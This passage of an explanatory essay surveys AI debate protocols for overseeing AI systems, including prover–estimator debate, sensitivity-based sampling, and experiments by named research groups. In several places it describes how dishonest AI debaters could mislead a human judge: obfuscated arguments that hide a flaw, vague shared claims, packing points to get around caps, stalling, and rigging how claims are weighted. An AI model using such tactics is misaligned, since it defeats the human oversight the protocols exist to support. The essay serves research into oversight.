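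A dishonest estimator could say the same about a sound argument. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that do not depend too delicately on each claim, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. In a stable argument, if no claim's probability is off by more than ε, the probability of a different conclusion is at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Suppose the prover claims that most of 99 studies show that free buses reduce traffic. If 66 studies support this, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To reject the conclusion, the estimator has to give at least one supporting study a 26% chance of being wrong, and the prover can challenge an estimate that far off. If only 50 support it, one faulty study is enough, so the estimator can reject the conclusion by giving each supporting study a 2% chance of being wrong. ρ is about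 4 for the first argument and 50 for the second.

An honest prover must be able to break its argument into stable pieces and answer all of them correctly, or the protocol will reject a true answer. An honest estimator can counter false arguments even when they are unstable, so the protocol errs toward rejecting too much. This guarantee holds only on average over many questions. A version dated July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

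### Debates that researchers have built

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models of one to eight billion parameters to play prover and estimator on QuALITY questions. The prover hardly changed during training, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. In a sample debate, the claims drifted away from the ones they were meant to support, and the estimates stayed near 50% even though the estimator was given the passage.

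Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn from this sort of training, as well as the models' size. But their models were very weak by current standards, another language model assessed the leaves, and limited computing power kept the trees shallow. Guan and Hou also did not test hidden flaws. The experiment is better evidence about training small models than about whether prover–estimator debate can defeat obfuscation.

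Arcadia Alignment, a research group, generated whole trees of possible debates to see which rounds are useful. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but not when the judge also saw a critique. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the debaters argued about complete solutions without splitting them into smaller claims.

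*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system for finding weaknesses in scientific papers. Five AI critics, each with a different speciality, build separate trees. An advocate for the paper answers each criticism, and the critic must then revise or withdraw it. A moderator may allow a single, more specific follow-up. With follow-ups, 40.3% of the criticisms were correct by the benchmark's standard, compared with 21.4% without them. Further levels of follow-up made the criticisms much less precise and found few additional weaknesses, so the system stops after one level.

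### Storing a repeated claim once

Lessons from the crowd platforms have to hold up in AI debate even when debaters try to exploit any rule. On Kialo, linking a claim lets one rebuttal reach every place where the claim appears. Linking may be unnecessary within a single AI debate, because refuting one essential claim is enough to win. It matters more when an argument rests on the combined weight of several pieces of evidence.

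Suppose 20 of the 66 studies in favour of free buses rely on the same survey of drivers. If the survey is worthless, only 46 supporting studies are left, fewer than half of the 99. If the survey is stored as one linked claim, the judge only has to check it once. If it is stored as 20 separate copies, a judge who checks one of the 66 studies at random still has a 30% chance of picking one that relies on it. Copies are therefore more misleading to a judge who counts studies than to one who samples them.

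A debater could exploit linking by keeping the shared claim vague. "Drivers would switch to the bus" might mean a few drivers in one branch and most drivers in another. When the opponent refutes the stronger version, the debater says it meant the weaker one. Barnes and Christiano encountered this tactic and added cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of the AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy does not know which branch the debate has followed since, so it can't tailor its answer to that branch. In debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part played this role.

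*Tree-of-Concerns* comes closest to testing shared claims. Its review step merges criticisms that overlap between the five trees. Without this step, precision fell from 40.3% to 34.6%, but the step also rejects and reclassifies criticisms, so merging may account for little of the difference. Merging also happens after the debates end, so a rebuttal in one tree can't help in another.

### Capping replies and choosing the strongest

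AI debate already has the strictest possible cap, since each debater makes one move at a time. Irving and colleagues tested such a cap on images of handwritten digits, with a program that saw only a few pixels as the judge. Given four random pixels, the judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the four pixels, the honest one won 85.2% of the time. With six random pixels, the judge was right only 59.4% of the time, so four pixels chosen by the debaters were more useful than six chosen at random.

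The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest program won only 59.7% of the time, so a cap may be of little use unless debaters also have to commit to a position. Part of the difference may come from the judge having to compare two digits instead of ten. The debaters also used pixels as evidence, which cannot be false the way sentences can.

Arcadia Alignment's results give less support for making debaters search for their strongest reply. Adding a critique often helped, but picking the most damaging of ten critiques made no clear difference compared with an ordinary one. The group could not rule out a small benefit, and its questions may have been too easy to show one.

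A cap also favours the side with one striking point over the side with many weak clues. If the case against free buses rests on ten weak clues, an opponent of free buses who may mention only one will look unconvincing. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that the other side has no reason to attack a weak clue that is honestly labelled as weak. Debaters can also get around a cap by packing several points into one claim or moving them to lower levels. For example, a tree with 4,096 leaves needs twelve levels instead of six if each claim has two replies instead of four.

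Prover–estimator debate has a separate reason to cap the number of claims in each step, q. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten. But no published experiment seems to vary only the number of replies a debater may make, so the best limit for human judges is unknown.

### When silence counts as agreement

A leaf on Kialo counts as justified by default when nobody has replied. In a debate, the lack of a reply can be stronger evidence that a claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one player falsely says that a pixel is green, the other can win by revealing it. If the other player leaves it hidden, the judge can treat the colour as agreed. Irving and colleagues played this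 game informally and found it extremely hard to lie, but left a formal experiment for later.

An opponent's silence about a claim is good evidence for that claim only when challenging it would have won the debate. Once the opponent has chosen one claim to attack, its silence about the others is very weak evidence, and the judge should treat them as unexamined. The judge should do the same with claims the opponent cannot check. Obfuscated arguments can mislead the judge because an opponent that cannot find the flaw leaves the false leaf unchallenged along with all the true ones.

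Asking for probabilities helps separate agreement from ignorance. An estimate of 99% is close to agreement, while 50% means the estimator doesn't know. In Guan and Hou's sample debate, the estimates were near 50%, so they wouldn't have settled anything.

Barnes and Christiano also tried making debaters give up a small part of their score to continue into a branch, because a dishonest debater could otherwise keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question. The debate ends if neither side will give up the points. This discourages stalling, but too large a penalty would also discourage honest objections. Researchers could test the rule by checking a sample of claims that neither debater challenged and counting how many were false.

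### Checking where the verdict would change

The simplest way to choose which claims a human should check is to mark each one whose reversal would change the verdict on the thesis. In the DebateLab tree about fan fiction, this would have picked out the claim about listening that decided the result. But a debater could make every claim decisive, leaving the judge with too many to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that penalises such arguments.

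At each step, the opponent can show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the debater who made it loses. Otherwise the opponent picks one of the supporting claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that claim. The opponent doesn't have to know where the flaw is, so hiding it no longer helps the other debater.

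If 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion that is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a random pick from the 66 is wrong about a quarter of the time. Ten picks would have about a 94% chance of including at least one wrong study. If each study rests on 99 smaller claims with the same two-thirds majority, one run of the debate has about a 1 in 16 chance of reaching a false leaf. The judge would have to assess 47 of the 9,801 leaves for a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 50 of the 99 studies were in favour, the opponent could object that the argument is too sensitive and win immediately.

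That saving does not apply to the tree of 4,096 leaves, because every leaf is essential. An opponent that picks at random has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the false one. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better than theirs if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

Sound arguments can also be sensitive to single errors. A mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong, so a dishonest opponent could get a good proof thrown out for being too sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

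Both sides must also agree in advance how the smaller claims combine. This is easy when the question is what a majority of studies found, but much harder when it is whether buses should be free, because people disagree about how to weigh cost against fairness. A debater that could choose the weights could make a false claim look unimportant, and the opponent would then seldom check it.

Li and colleagues' results are mathematical, and nobody seems to have tried the protocol with human judges. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true leaves, an honest debater has a 91% chance of losing at least one of 47 checks, and losing one is enough to lose the debate. Several judges could assess each leaf, but voting would not remove every mistake. The most accurate groups in Carro and colleagues' experiments used weighted voting and were right 65.3% of the time after a debate.
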